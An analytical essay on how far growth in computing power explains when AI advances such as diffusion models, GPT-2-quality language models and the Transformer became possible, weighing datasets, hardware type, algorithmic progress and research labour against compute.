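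For five years, nobody had shown that diffusion models produced good pictures. The leading method was the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) then showed that diffusion models could match the best GANs on CIFAR-10. By 2024, people were using them for images, video, protein design and weather forecasting, according to *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps* (Turner, Diaconu and colleagues, 2024).

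The most important change in 2020 was to the training objective, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. The 2015 objective measures how many bits it would take to store an image using the model. In terms of noise prediction, it is a sum of squared errors with a different weight for each noise level. With the settings Ho's team used, an error at level 2 counts about 50 times as much as one at level 500. As a result, much of the training goes toward removing noise too faint to see. Ho and colleagues dropped the weights and counted all levels equally.

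The table shows the effect on CIFAR-10. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, and lower is better. The last column is an upper limit on the bits needed per colour value.

| Version | FID | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 model | not reported | 5.40 |
| 2020 network, weighted objective | 13.51 | 3.70 |
| 2020 network, equal weights | 3.17 | 3.75 |

The new objective lowered diffusion's score from 13.51 to 3.17 (lower is better) without extra compute. A leading GAN scored 3.26 under the same conditions, so diffusion would have done much worse than the GAN without that objective. The fall from 5.40 to 3.70 bits reflects both a better network and more compute, and the experiments don't show how much each contributed.

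On photographs of bedrooms, a model with 256 million weights scored 4.90, better than the 6.36 of a model with 114 million. The larger model trained for fewer than half as many steps, so the two used nearly the same compute. The improvement came from using that compute for a larger model instead of more training steps. Ho's team published no test of how much additional compute would have helped.

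Ho and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run took 10.6 hours on one Google TPU v3 machine, which can do at most 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP in that time. Microsoft used comparable compute in 2015, the year diffusion models appeared, to train He's 152-layer image classifier, which took about 10^19 FLOP based on its published settings. Krizhevsky's two gaming cards of 2012 would have needed about two months for the CIFAR-10 run if they ran at the same share of their top speed as the TPU. The experiments to choose settings did not use much compute either. Ho and colleagues tried four dropout values and three kinds of noise schedule, but set the learning rate, batch size and number of noise levels without a systematic search.

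Other things did have to come first. The network combined an image-processing design from 2015 with self-attention and a normalisation method from 2018. The idea of predicting noise drew on work by Yang Song and Stefano Ermon, who had generated images with a closely related method in 2019. Researchers in 2015 also lacked a suitable measure of image quality, because FID dates from 2017. Judging the two objectives by bits, where lower is better, would have led them to reject the better one, which scored 3.75 against 3.70. GANs were also already producing striking pictures, so researchers had little reason to work on a method that didn't.

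Diffusion needed more inference compute than a GAN, because it took 1,000 passes to make a picture instead of one. Making 128 pictures of 256 by 256 pixels took five minutes on the TPU machine, which was inconvenient for a product but fast enough for research. Compute explains the later spread of diffusion better than its start. In 2020 GANs still did better on larger photographs, and the text-to-image systems of 2022 used far more compute and hundreds of millions of captioned pictures.

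### GPT-2 for $73

OpenAI trained GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion weights, for about $43,000 in 2019. *OpenGPT-2*, an account of an early copy, put the cost at about $50,000. In January 2026, Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* described a run that matched GPT-2 for $73. The model, trained with his nanochat recipe, scored 0.2585 on CORE, a combination of 22 tests on which GPT-2 scores 0.2565. This is effectively a tie, since nanochat's *Leaderboard* shows scores from 0.251 to 0.268 for seven identical runs of a later version.

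OpenAI never said how often GPT-2 read its training text, which came to about 11 billion tokens. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, assumes ten times, which gives these figures:

| | GPT-2 (2019) | nanochat (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 32 TPU v3 machines, 168 hours | 8 H100 GPUs, 3.04 hours |
| Cost | $43,000 | $73 |
| Tokens read, with repeats | 107 billion | 8.8 billion |
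| Training compute | 10^21 FLOP | 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP |
| Share of the chips' top speed | 12% | 50% |

Gundlach estimates that the price of computing fell about 11-fold by 2024, but the calculation uses an H100 speed that applies only to 8-bit arithmetic or to networks with many zero weights. Karpathy's January run used 16-bit arithmetic, for which the chip's top speed is half as high. At $3 per GPU-hour, an operation in 2026 cost about a sixth of what it did in 2019. At that price, GPT-2's original training run would cost about $6,800, still 93 times as much as nanochat's. Doing fewer operations accounts for a factor of 22, and keeping the chips busier for a factor of about 4. If GPT-2 was trained on 20 passes through its text, the factors are 44 and 2.

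Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, guessed at a split of the whole 600-fold saving.

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Software optimisation | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

The FLOP counts support Gundlach's estimates quite well. His factors for algorithms and data multiply to 40, within the range of 22 to 44, and his factor of 2.5 for optimisation lies between 2 and 4. The counts can't be used to work out how much of the 40 came from algorithms and how much from data. Gundlach thinks much of the data gain came from training on more text once instead of repeating a small collection. He estimates that higher-quality text alone gave a factor of 2 to 4.

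### When the modern recipe could first have run

Training nanochat took 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP, less than half of what AlphaGo needed. The eight GPUs that trained the larger Transformer in 2017 could have trained nanochat in about a week. From late 2010, a hundred GTX 580s could have trained AlphaGo. They would have taken ten days to train nanochat at a third of their top speed, or three weeks at a sixth. Three weeks is more realistic, because the model would not have fitted in one card's memory and its builders would have had to split it across several. In 2002, the Earth Simulator could have trained it in two weeks.

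These dates assume that someone also had the training text. Karpathy used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. To build it, the company Hugging Face had Llama 3 70B, a language model from 2024, grade about half a million pages for educational value. Hugging Face then trained a small program to imitate those grades and used it to grade vastly more pages. Training Llama 3 70B took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than 100,000 times as much as training nanochat. Data is therefore the part of Byrnes's split that, in practice, needed larger models to exist first.

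But people could have done the grading. At a minute a page, half a million pages take about 8,300 hours, or between four and five working years, and Li's team organised a much larger labelling job for ImageNet. Without the data improvements, Byrnes's factor of 8 implies 3.5 × 10^20 FLOP, which would have taken the same hundred cards two and a half months at a third of their speed. Either way, in about 2011 a well-funded laboratory could have afforded the hardware for a model as good as GPT-2, eight years before OpenAI built one.

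Nobody had tried this recipe on earlier language models of this size, so it had not failed on them. Its central idea, the Transformer, did not exist until 2017, although it may have had an advantage over the LSTM even at very small scale. Most of the other improvements came later. The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small version of GPT-2 to a fixed loss on eight H100s as fast as possible, shows how quickly improvements can come once people look for them. The time fell from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 3 minutes by January 2025, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*.

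By March 2026, the record was 1.43 minutes, 31 times faster than the starting time on the same hardware. METR (2026), a group that measures what AI systems can do, sorted the 77 records by origin. Techniques taken directly from papers and software libraries gave a 6.7-fold speedup, adaptations of existing work 3.0-fold and new inventions 1.6-fold. Fairly routine changes accounted for a factor of about 21 out of the total 31. Some of the changes work only at that model size, so larger models would not get the full speedup.

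Cheap compute helped here too. A 45-minute run costs about $18, and the same trial would have occupied the hundred cards of 2010 for two or three days. By 2026, though, labour was the larger expense. METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement took very roughly $2,500 of human work. At that rate, halving the run time again would take about $170,000 of labour.

### What was missing

| Advance | Ideas | Data | Tools | Attention |
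|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes for deep networks | Right size for starting weights, normalisation, residual connections | Enough for small tests | Enough for small tests | Few people trained deep networks before 2010 |
| Diffusion models | Predicting noise, equal weights for all noise levels | Not a limit in 2020 | Better image networks, FID | GANs drew most of the effort |
| GPT-2 by the modern recipe | The Transformer and later refinements | Well-filtered web text | Fast training software | No public contest to cut the cost until 2024 |

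Only the weak form of the timing claim fits every row of the table. The strong form cannot account for any of the ideas in those rows. The moderate form is weakened by the lag between enough compute becoming available and the advance itself, which was about five years for diffusion models, eight for a model of GPT-2's quality and perhaps ten for residual connections.

Defenders of the moderate form could still count researchers' attention as an effect of compute, because cheap graphics cards drew people to neural networks after 2012. This explanation fits the fixes for deep networks fairly well but fits diffusion models badly, because by 2015 the field already had many researchers and good hardware, and most people working on image generation chose GANs.

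## What the cases share and where they differ

The table below compares the main cases. Its lag column gives the years to success, measured both from the first machine that could have done the job and from the date when one research group could have afforded the compute. The sign ≈ marks an estimate.

| Case | Core idea | Hardware first sufficed | One group could afford it | Success | Lag in years | Other missing inputs |
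|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1989 | ≈1997 | ≈2007–2010 | 2012 | ≈15 / ≈2–5 | Labelled photographs, dropout |
| AlphaGo | 1994–2006 | ≈2002 | ≈2007–2011 | 2015 | ≈13 / ≈4–8 | A large team, the example of image recognition |
| Transformer | 2014 | ≈1997 | by ≈2012 | 2017 | ≈20 / at least ≈5 | Attention, residual connections |
| Reasoning models | 2022 | ≈2020 | ≈2022 | 2024 | ≈4 / ≈2 | Room for long answers, mathematical text |
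| Home chess program at Kasparov's level | before 1997 | before ≈1995 | ≈1995 | ≈2005 | over ≈10 / ≈10 | Better search, test games |
| NNUE | 1990s | before ≈2005 | ≈2005 | 2018 | over ≈13 / ≈13 | The example of AlphaZero |
| Residual connections | 1990s | ≈1997 | ≈2005 | 2015 | ≈18 / ≈10 | Starting weights, normalisation, researchers |
| Diffusion models | 2015 | ≈2002 | ≈2012–2015 | 2020 | ≈18 / ≈5–8 | A better training objective, better networks |
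| A model as good as GPT-2 | 2017 | ≈2002 | ≈2011 | 2019 | ≈17 / ≈8 | The Transformer, well-filtered text |

The earliest hardware dates assume a supercomputer running at full speed. ASCI Red would have needed just under six weeks to train the smaller Transformer of 2017, and the Earth Simulator would have needed five days to train the diffusion model of 2020.

Compute was nearly the last input to arrive for reasoning models, which came about two years after a good enough base model. For AlexNet, cheap graphics cards and a large collection of labelled photographs arrived at nearly the same time. In the other seven cases, a research group could have afforded the compute at least four years before the success, but another necessary input arrived later.

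The median lag between the compute becoming affordable and the breakthrough is five to eight years, depending on which ends of the ranges are used. The moderate form of the timing claim, which allows a lag of a few years, fits two of the nine cases well and two or three more on a generous reading. Money and attention don't neatly explain the differences in lag either. Three people built AlexNet soon after the graphics cards became cheap, while diffusion took at least five years even though many researchers were working in the field.

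The lags from the first machine are much longer but need less explanation. *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* argues that an invention won't happen unless it is technically possible and has a market. A lab that used its computer for nuclear-weapons work would not have lent it to a few people who wanted to classify photographs.

As with AlphaGo, all these dates assume that researchers already know the finished method. If finding it takes twenty full attempts within the same budget and time, the compute becomes affordable about four years later at the 1990s rate of doubling every year, or six or seven years later at the rate Nvidia's best cards improved between 2007 and 2010. Allowing for these attempts would remove most of the lag for AlphaGo and the Transformer, but would still leave several years for chess engines and residual connections.

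### Whether the data came last

The physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross has proposed that datasets, not algorithms, limit progress in AI. In Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, he lists six famous advances and gives the age of the algorithm and the dataset behind each.

| Advance | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of spontaneous speech, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
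| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show Jeopardy!, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet classifies photographs, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays Atari games, 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | 18.2 | 2.7 |

His arithmetic is right, but he dates each algorithm from its first publication and Watson's documents from their last update, a year before the contest. Wikipedia, one of Watson's sources, was already ten years old. Google collected its web pages in the year of the result, and a company that collects fresh pages for every new system will always have a recent dataset.

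In two other cases, data was hardly the obstacle. Deep Blue had a collection of 700,000 grandmaster games, but its strength came mainly from the speed of its search. The Atari "dataset" is software for running more than fifty old video games, and DeepMind's program generated its own training data by playing them.

Wissner-Gross also leaves out hardware. AlexNet came three years after the release of ImageNet and two to five years after affordable graphics cards, so the short delay after the dataset can't show whether data or compute had held it back. He chose his six cases from the most publicised successes, and others fit his pattern less well. The diffusion model of 2020 was trained on CIFAR-10, which was eleven years old, and most of the online Go records available to AlphaGo's builders were more than three years old.

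He suggested that existing algorithms and hardware might soon pass standard exams and write long creative works if someone trained them on the right data. Language models did learn to do such things, but they used a new algorithm, the Transformer, and far more compute. Training GPT-3 took about 3,000 times as much compute as training AlphaGo.

Datasets may still affect timing in a way that his averages miss. The textbook chapter *Datasets* describes a dataset as part of how researchers define a problem, and credits datasets with shaping research communities. ImageNet gave computer vision a contest in which a lead of ten percentage points was hard to overlook. But people also tend to build a dataset when they think a problem is close to being solved. Success would then soon follow even if a lack of data had not been the obstacle.

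### The kind of hardware

Sara Hooker argues in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that the type of hardware matters as well as the amount. An idea wins the lottery if it succeeds because it suits the machines and software of its day, not because it is better than its rivals. Ordinary processors suited neural networks badly because they run complex instructions largely in sequence and fetch all their data through a narrow channel from memory. Training a network consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, so the processor spends much of its time waiting for data.

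Her best evidence is a Google system that learned to recognise cats in 2012 using 16,000 processor cores. A year later, by her account, another group solved the same task with two cores and four GPUs. If each core ran at roughly 10^10 FLOP per second, Google's system had perhaps ten times the top speed of the four GPUs. An estimate of the enabling compute based on Google's hardware would therefore have been far too high.

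Engineers built special chips for neural networks in the 1990s, but without a consumer market they could not afford to keep improving them. Video games gave GPUs such a market. Researchers also lacked convenient software for neural networks until Matlab's tools came out in 1992, followed by Torch in 2002. Before the mid-1990s, most AI researchers used LISP or Prolog, which were designed for logic.

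Hooker goes too far in writing that it "simply wasn't possible" to train networks with multiple layers on ordinary processors. A home computer from 2005 could probably have trained a 56-layer network on small images. Unsuitable hardware explains some of AlexNet's delay but not the delays in chess, where engines run very well on ordinary processors.

The Transformer looks like a lottery winner because it turns text into the matrix multiplications that GPUs do best. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that this fit attracted tools, benchmarks and investment, which made the design's dominance look inevitable, but adds that this doesn't prove the alternatives were better. The MIT comparison of Transformers with LSTMs partly tests the effect of the fit, because it measured FLOP instead of hours. The LSTM's slowness on a GPU therefore didn't count against it, yet it still fell far behind, so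 a good fit with GPUs can't directly explain the gap.

Beren (2023), in *GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture*, rejects the idea that hardware arbitrarily determines which methods succeed. He argues that brains and artificial networks follow the same principles, adapted to different constraints. A brain has to save energy and learn from one experience at a time. A GPU has plenty of energy but handles only large, regular calculations well, and has little memory relative to its speed. Beren says he states this view more strongly than he believes it. The view is compatible with much of Hooker's argument, because the same principles could succeed in the end while the available hardware determines which version of them succeeds first, and when.

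Hooker reports that capsule networks, a design meant to recognise objects from different angles, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. If almost all the growth in the world's compute came from GPUs, it could continue for years without bringing such a method much closer to success.

Successful methods also influence hardware. According to Dean (2022), the early successes of deep learning led designers to build chips that suited it even better than GPUs. Before 2012, gamers paid for faster graphics cards whether or not neural networks worked. Much of the growth in compute since 2012 has resulted from successful methods, so it can't simply be treated as their cause.

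### Ideas in the air

Another explanation is that inventions come when a society is ready for them. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently at about the same time. According to Kelly (2010), at least six men claimed to have applied electricity to the railway. Ogburn and Thomas suggested that the electric railway may have been inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

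The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries come when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. Compute is one of the tools. Mark Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, concludes from surveys of hundreds of important technologies that almost every one was invented by several teams at nearly the same time. The causes he gives include changes in demand and cheaper materials.

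It is uncertain how common simultaneous discovery is. Matt Clancy argues in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists of simultaneous discoveries show only that they can happen, because nobody who compiled the lists surveyed all the ideas that might have had a second discoverer.

Several advances in the table arrived in bunches, among them the image networks of 2011 and 2012 and the large Go networks of 2014. Bunching is not a reliable sign that compute had just become available, because highway and residual networks appeared in the same year, about ten years after the compute for a small test became affordable.

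Inventions also bunched together long before computers, and any shared input can cause such bunching. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* gives the example of Alexander Graham Bell, who reached the patent office a few hours before Elisha Gray in 1876.

Near-simultaneous arrival is weak evidence that compute determined the timing. Suppose it occurs in 80% of cases where compute came last and in 60% of cases where some other shared input came last. Someone who first thought the two equally likely should, after seeing near-simultaneous arrivals, raise the probability that compute came last from 50% to 57%. It would be more informative to know whether the groups with the most compute succeeded first, and whether the arrivals followed a fall in hardware prices or a famous paper.

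### How closely software gains follow hardware gains

If faster hardware brings new methods, algorithms should improve at roughly the same pace as hardware. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found something like this. In most of the fields she could measure, the gains from algorithms were 50–100% as large as those from hardware. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, with roughly half of that coming from hardware. In factoring, the record number had grown by 5.5 digits a year, but the computing time used had also grown about ten-thousandfold, so she could not separate the contributions of algorithms and hardware.

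The figures she collected vary more than her summary suggests. The last column below compares the gains on a logarithmic scale, where 100% means that algorithms and hardware multiplied speed by the same factor. The yearly hardware figures assume a doubling every two years.

| Field | Gain from algorithms | Gain from hardware | Algorithms relative to hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulating simple models of magnetism, 1970–1995 | 10^7 | 10^3 | 233% |
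| Planning problems with whole-number choices, 1991–2007 | 2 per year | 1.4 per year | 200% |
| Linear programming, before 2004 | 3,300 | 1,600 | 110% |
| SAT-solving competitions, 2007–2011 | 1.05–1.15 per year | 1.4 per year | 14–40% |

A later, broader study, *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021), found a similar spread across 113 families of algorithms, each for one kind of problem. For large problems, 43% of the families improved at least as fast as hardware, including 14% that improved far faster, according to VentureBeat's *Improved algorithms may be more important for AI performance than faster hardware*. The rest improved more slowly. In image recognition, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* estimates that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, much faster than chips improved.

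Hanson thought that even a rough match needed an explanation. In *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, a response to a draft of Grace's report, he suggested that there are always plenty of decent ideas for algorithms, and that faster machines let people explore more of them. He later added another possibility, that people already know better algorithms but these help only on bigger machines.

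Sorting a list is an example of the latter. Bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items, takes about n² steps for n items, while merge sort takes about n × log₂ n. Merge sort is about 100 times faster for a thousand items and 50,000 times faster for a million. If people sort longer lists as computers improve, the measured gain from software will rise along with hardware without anyone inventing a new method. The two rates can therefore match even when methods arrive long before the hardware that makes them valuable.

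By 2013, single processors were improving more slowly than before, but improvement in parallel hardware had not slowed. If Hanson's first explanation is right, algorithms that run step by step should then have begun to improve more slowly too. Chess does not clearly support this prediction. Between 2013 and 2021, Stockfish's efficiency grew much faster than the speed of desktop processors. But its volunteers tested changes on many computers at once, so growth in the compute for its experiments had not slowed.

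### Choosing cases after the fact

Grace warned that people tend to report on algorithms that have improved unusually fast, and her own material on SAT solvers includes an example. The solvers' performance in competitions rose by 5–15% a year. But one problem that the computer scientist João Marques-Silva chose to illustrate progress took more than 3,000 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001. That is a speedup of at least 300,000 times, whereas 15% a year for seven years gives 2.7 times. The two figures cover different periods, and some of the speedup may come from faster computers, but most of the gap must come from the choice of problem.

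The history of AI methods has a similar bias. Researchers use the best machines they can get, so almost any successful project uses an amount of compute that has only recently become available. If that amount is taken as the threshold, the threshold will appear to have been reached just before the success, even if good ideas arrived at random and compute had nothing to do with it. The first success can also use many times more compute than the minimum needed, as KataGo showed for Go.

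People also forget the methods that received a lot of compute and still failed. Suppose 100 methods each get a hundred times more compute, and five of them then succeed. A historian who studies only those five will find that success followed compute every time, but someone who had predicted that all 100 would succeed would have been wrong about 95 of them.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends, chosen because they seemed likely to contain some, and found jumps of more than ten years' progress in 20 of them. The trends weren't a random sample, so it treats its rates as a loose upper bound for technology in general. The nine cases in the table need similar caution, because all of them are well known and all succeeded. A method that has had enough compute since 2005 and still hasn't worked has a lag of over twenty years,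 but a table of successes leaves it out. The true median lag could therefore be much longer than five to eight years.

A fair sample would need a rule for choosing methods that doesn't depend on how they turned out. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* partly does this by including all 128 families of algorithms discussed in at least one of 57 textbooks, but textbooks leave out most failures. For AI, one could take every new learning method presented at a major conference in 1995, 2000 and 2005, and run each at several levels of compute. The experiments would show how much compute a method needs to beat its best rival, if it ever does, without using the date of its success. Most of these runs would take little compute by today's standards, since the original researchers had so little.

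For each year after the necessary compute became affordable, one could then calculate what share of the methods that had not yet succeeded did so that year. If compute is usually the last missing input, that share should be high in the first few years and then fall, because the remaining methods lack something else. If compute is only a minimum requirement, the share should be about the same in the twelfth year as in the second.

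## Whether new methods would keep coming if compute stopped growing

If the world's stock of AI chips stopped growing tomorrow and the largest training run stayed the size it is now, the lags in earlier cases suggest that new methods would keep appearing for years. If methods typically succeed five to eight years after a research group can afford the compute they need, some that today's hardware allows are still to come. If the strong form of the timing claim is right, new methods would instead stop appearing almost at once, because every method that today's hardware allows would already be here.

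If compute stopped growing, the speed at which new methods arrived would depend on how compute helps researchers find them. More compute lets researchers run more experiments, which gives them more chances to find something that works. It also lets them run larger experiments, in which a good method that depends on scale stands out even if its inventors set it up badly. Larger experiments reveal which methods stop working at scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many improvements "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

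### What the methods in two recent models cost to develop

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. Barnett added up the compute for all the experiments in the paper that introduced each innovation. The total was 4 × 10^19 FLOP for the Transformer and about 10^23 FLOP for DeepMind's correction to Kaplan's rule. Nine innovations took a negligible amount. Most of the nine are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so testing them requires many chips at once but no full training run.

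Among the other 27 innovations, compute per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. The speed of the hardware researchers used roughly doubled each year, but the price of computing fell only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have fitted under a cap on compute. The counts below come from his catalogue.

| Cap on compute per innovation (FLOP) | Innovations that fit, out of 36 | Those from 2024 that fit, out of 8 |
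|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 11 (31%) | 0 |
| 10^20 | 14 (39%) | 0 |
| 10^21 (roughly GPT-2's training compute) | 18 (50%) | 0 |
| 10^22 | 24 (67%) | 1 |
| 10^23 | 29 (81%) | 3 |
| 10^24 | 36 (100%) | 8 |

He concluded that caps alone would probably not slow progress dramatically. A hardware cap of eight Nvidia H100 chips would also have allowed about half of the innovations. But that estimate covers only the 23 innovations whose hardware is known and leaves out ten of the twelve that used more than 10^22 FLOP. Eight H100s running at 40% of their top speed would need about a year to do 10^23 FLOP.

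The conclusion looks less certain in light of the table's last column, which shows that a cap that allows half the catalogue allows nothing from 2024. However, researchers in 2024 may have used more compute than they needed. Porian's team found the right way to divide a training budget using runs of at most about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

Barnett's estimates leave out failed trials, later tests at larger scale and the earlier research behind each innovation, so they understate the compute that researchers used. They may still overstate the compute that researchers needed, since people with less of it would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. Barnett's catalogue of innovations also leaves out closed models and everything after pre-training, including reinforcement learning for reasoning. It counts the Transformer and a better way of splitting text into tokens as one innovation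 each, although their effects are very different.

A freeze would be much less restrictive than these caps. Barnett projected that the median compute-intensive innovation would take 10^24 FLOP by 2028, which is 10 to 100 times less than the training compute of the leading models of 2025. A large laboratory could run many such projects even if its compute stopped growing.

Sanderson and colleagues point to DeepSeek-V3 as a sign that models would keep improving without more compute. Its training took 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on better chips and performed no better. This shows how much compute a good method can save in the final training run, but finding the method also took compute. Developing the five innovations in Barnett's catalogue that came from DeepSeek itself took about 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP, a sixth of the compute used to train the base model.

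### Efficiency gains at a fixed amount of compute

Forethought used an earlier version of the MIT group's results to estimate how fast algorithms improved between 2017 and 2025. At the growing amounts of compute developers used, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, it rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months.

Most of the 155-fold gain comes from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, which by Forethought's figures gives a factor of about 60 at this scale. Everything else contributed a factor of only 2.6 over eight years, a doubling time of almost six years.

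These figures depend on the long extrapolation in the MIT work, and the group has since lowered its totals. The figures also describe a very small training run. Even the smaller Transformer of 2017 used about three times as much compute, and few people after that tried to build the best possible language model with so little. The rate could be quite different at another fixed amount of compute.

Forethought thinks its result could either lower or raise expectations for progress with fixed compute. On the simple reading, progress at fixed compute was slower than people thought, so it would be slower in future too. Davidson adds another reason for pessimism. Researchers may have been picking the easiest improvements at each new scale of hardware, and they would run out of these if the scale stopped growing. He cites image recognition, where OpenAI estimated that efficiency at a fixed level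 of performance doubled every 16 months, while Epoch AI estimated a doubling time of 9 months for progress overall. The comparison depends partly on the performance level chosen, since an easy target makes old methods look better.

If compute stopped growing at a high level, researchers might still find more new methods than the past would suggest. If each scale of compute has its own stock of useful methods, the stock at 10^27 FLOP may be much richer than the one at 10^18, and researchers have barely begun to explore it.

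Researchers might also start looking for different kinds of methods. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest that methods which favour large scale may be common because compute was growing, which gave researchers little reason to look for methods that help only at scales they had already passed. Under a long freeze, researchers would have strong reason to get more out of runs of a fixed size, as university laboratories already do. This is plausible, but modern AI has had no such freeze to test it on.

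### What yearly rates leave out

Estimates of algorithmic progress usually give a rate per year. Gwern argues that this progress is just compute in another form, because growing compute made possible the experiments that produced it. He concludes that a yearly rate cannot be used to predict what would happen if compute stopped growing.

If efficiency and experiment compute both triple every year, those trends alone aren't enough to tell whether the discoveries behind the efficiency gains depend on compute growth. The discoveries would continue at the same pace without that growth if they come from people having more time to think, but would stop if they come only from growth in experiment compute.

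Gwern was answering someone who argued that a ban on training runs above the current size would do little to slow algorithmic progress, because researchers find new methods in many small runs. Both could be right, because total compute for experiments could keep growing under such a ban but not under a freeze on compute.

But Gwern goes too far in expecting algorithmic progress to stagnate when compute does. A laboratory whose compute stopped growing would still run experiments, adding to the total done so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the machines that exist now could repeat all the AI computing ever done in about ten months. If capacity stopped growing today, the total computing done would double in ten months, double again in the next 20, and then take more than three years to double a third time.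 If discoveries depend on the total amount of experimenting, they would keep coming, but more and more slowly.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models a view like Gwern's. It uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that AI agents complete half the time. The time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the model, experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, so halving compute growth halves the growth of the time horizon. If researchers are also an input and their numbers keep growing, the reduction is about 45%. By the same formula, stopping compute growth completely would reduce the growth of the time horizon by about 90%.

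Part of that loss comes directly from training runs no longer getting bigger. The rest follows from an assumption about research. Whitfill and colleagues call this assumption contestable and chose it partly for simplicity, so the model is not independent evidence for Gwern's view.

### Better methods attract more compute

Better methods also increase demand for compute. When DeepSeek's efficient models appeared in early 2025, Epoch AI argued that demand for AI chips would rise, though many commentators expected it to fall. Epoch noted that spending on AI compute had risen more than a thousandfold while algorithms were rapidly becoming more efficient. A better method makes a large training run more worthwhile, because the same money buys a more capable model. It also makes AI services cheaper, so businesses use more of them, especially where they can replace human work.

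Growth in AI compute doesn't have to continue forever. Spending on computers in general rose to about 1% of the economy by 2000, and that share fell once most people had the machines they wanted.

The effect of a freeze would therefore depend on its cause. If a government imposed one while AI was still very profitable, laboratories could spend their money on researchers instead of chips. If compute stopped growing because customers had enough AI, laboratories would have less money for both. New methods would then arrive more slowly, and someone looking back might wrongly blame the shortage of compute alone.

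### Whether researchers can replace compute

In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input, such as researchers, can replace another, such as compute. If it is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more compute for experiments. If it is 1 or more, enough researchers can make up for any shortage of compute by designing better experiments, running smaller ones or stopping bad ones early.

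Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works through the consequences with a standard formula:

speed of progress = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is compute and L is research labour, both set to 1 today, and the elasticity equals 1 / (1 − ρ). Holding K at 1 gives these speeds, relative to today's:

| Elasticity | ρ | Speed with ten times the labour | Highest speed with unlimited labour |
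|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 3.0 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | No limit |

Estimates of ρ from other industries run from −1.2 to −0.15. Forethought has not measured ρ in AI research but thinks it is between −0.2 and 0, because lower values imply limits on the speed of progress, such as two or six times today's, that look too low for an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers. The value of ρ makes fairly little difference if labour grows tenfold, but an enormous difference if AI systems can supply a million times more.

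Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the laboratories used much more compute per researcher. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which means that compute and researchers can easily replace each other.

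They then measured compute instead by the number of experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs grew so fast that the cost of such an experiment rose faster than researchers' pay, even as each FLOP got cheaper. The estimated elasticity of substitution was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers cannot replace experiments at all.

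The estimates disagree because nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. The data cannot settle this, because there are only 27 yearly observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments, which would make experiment compute nine times the compute for final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio was constant, but it could badly distort the second estimate if the true ratio changed over time.

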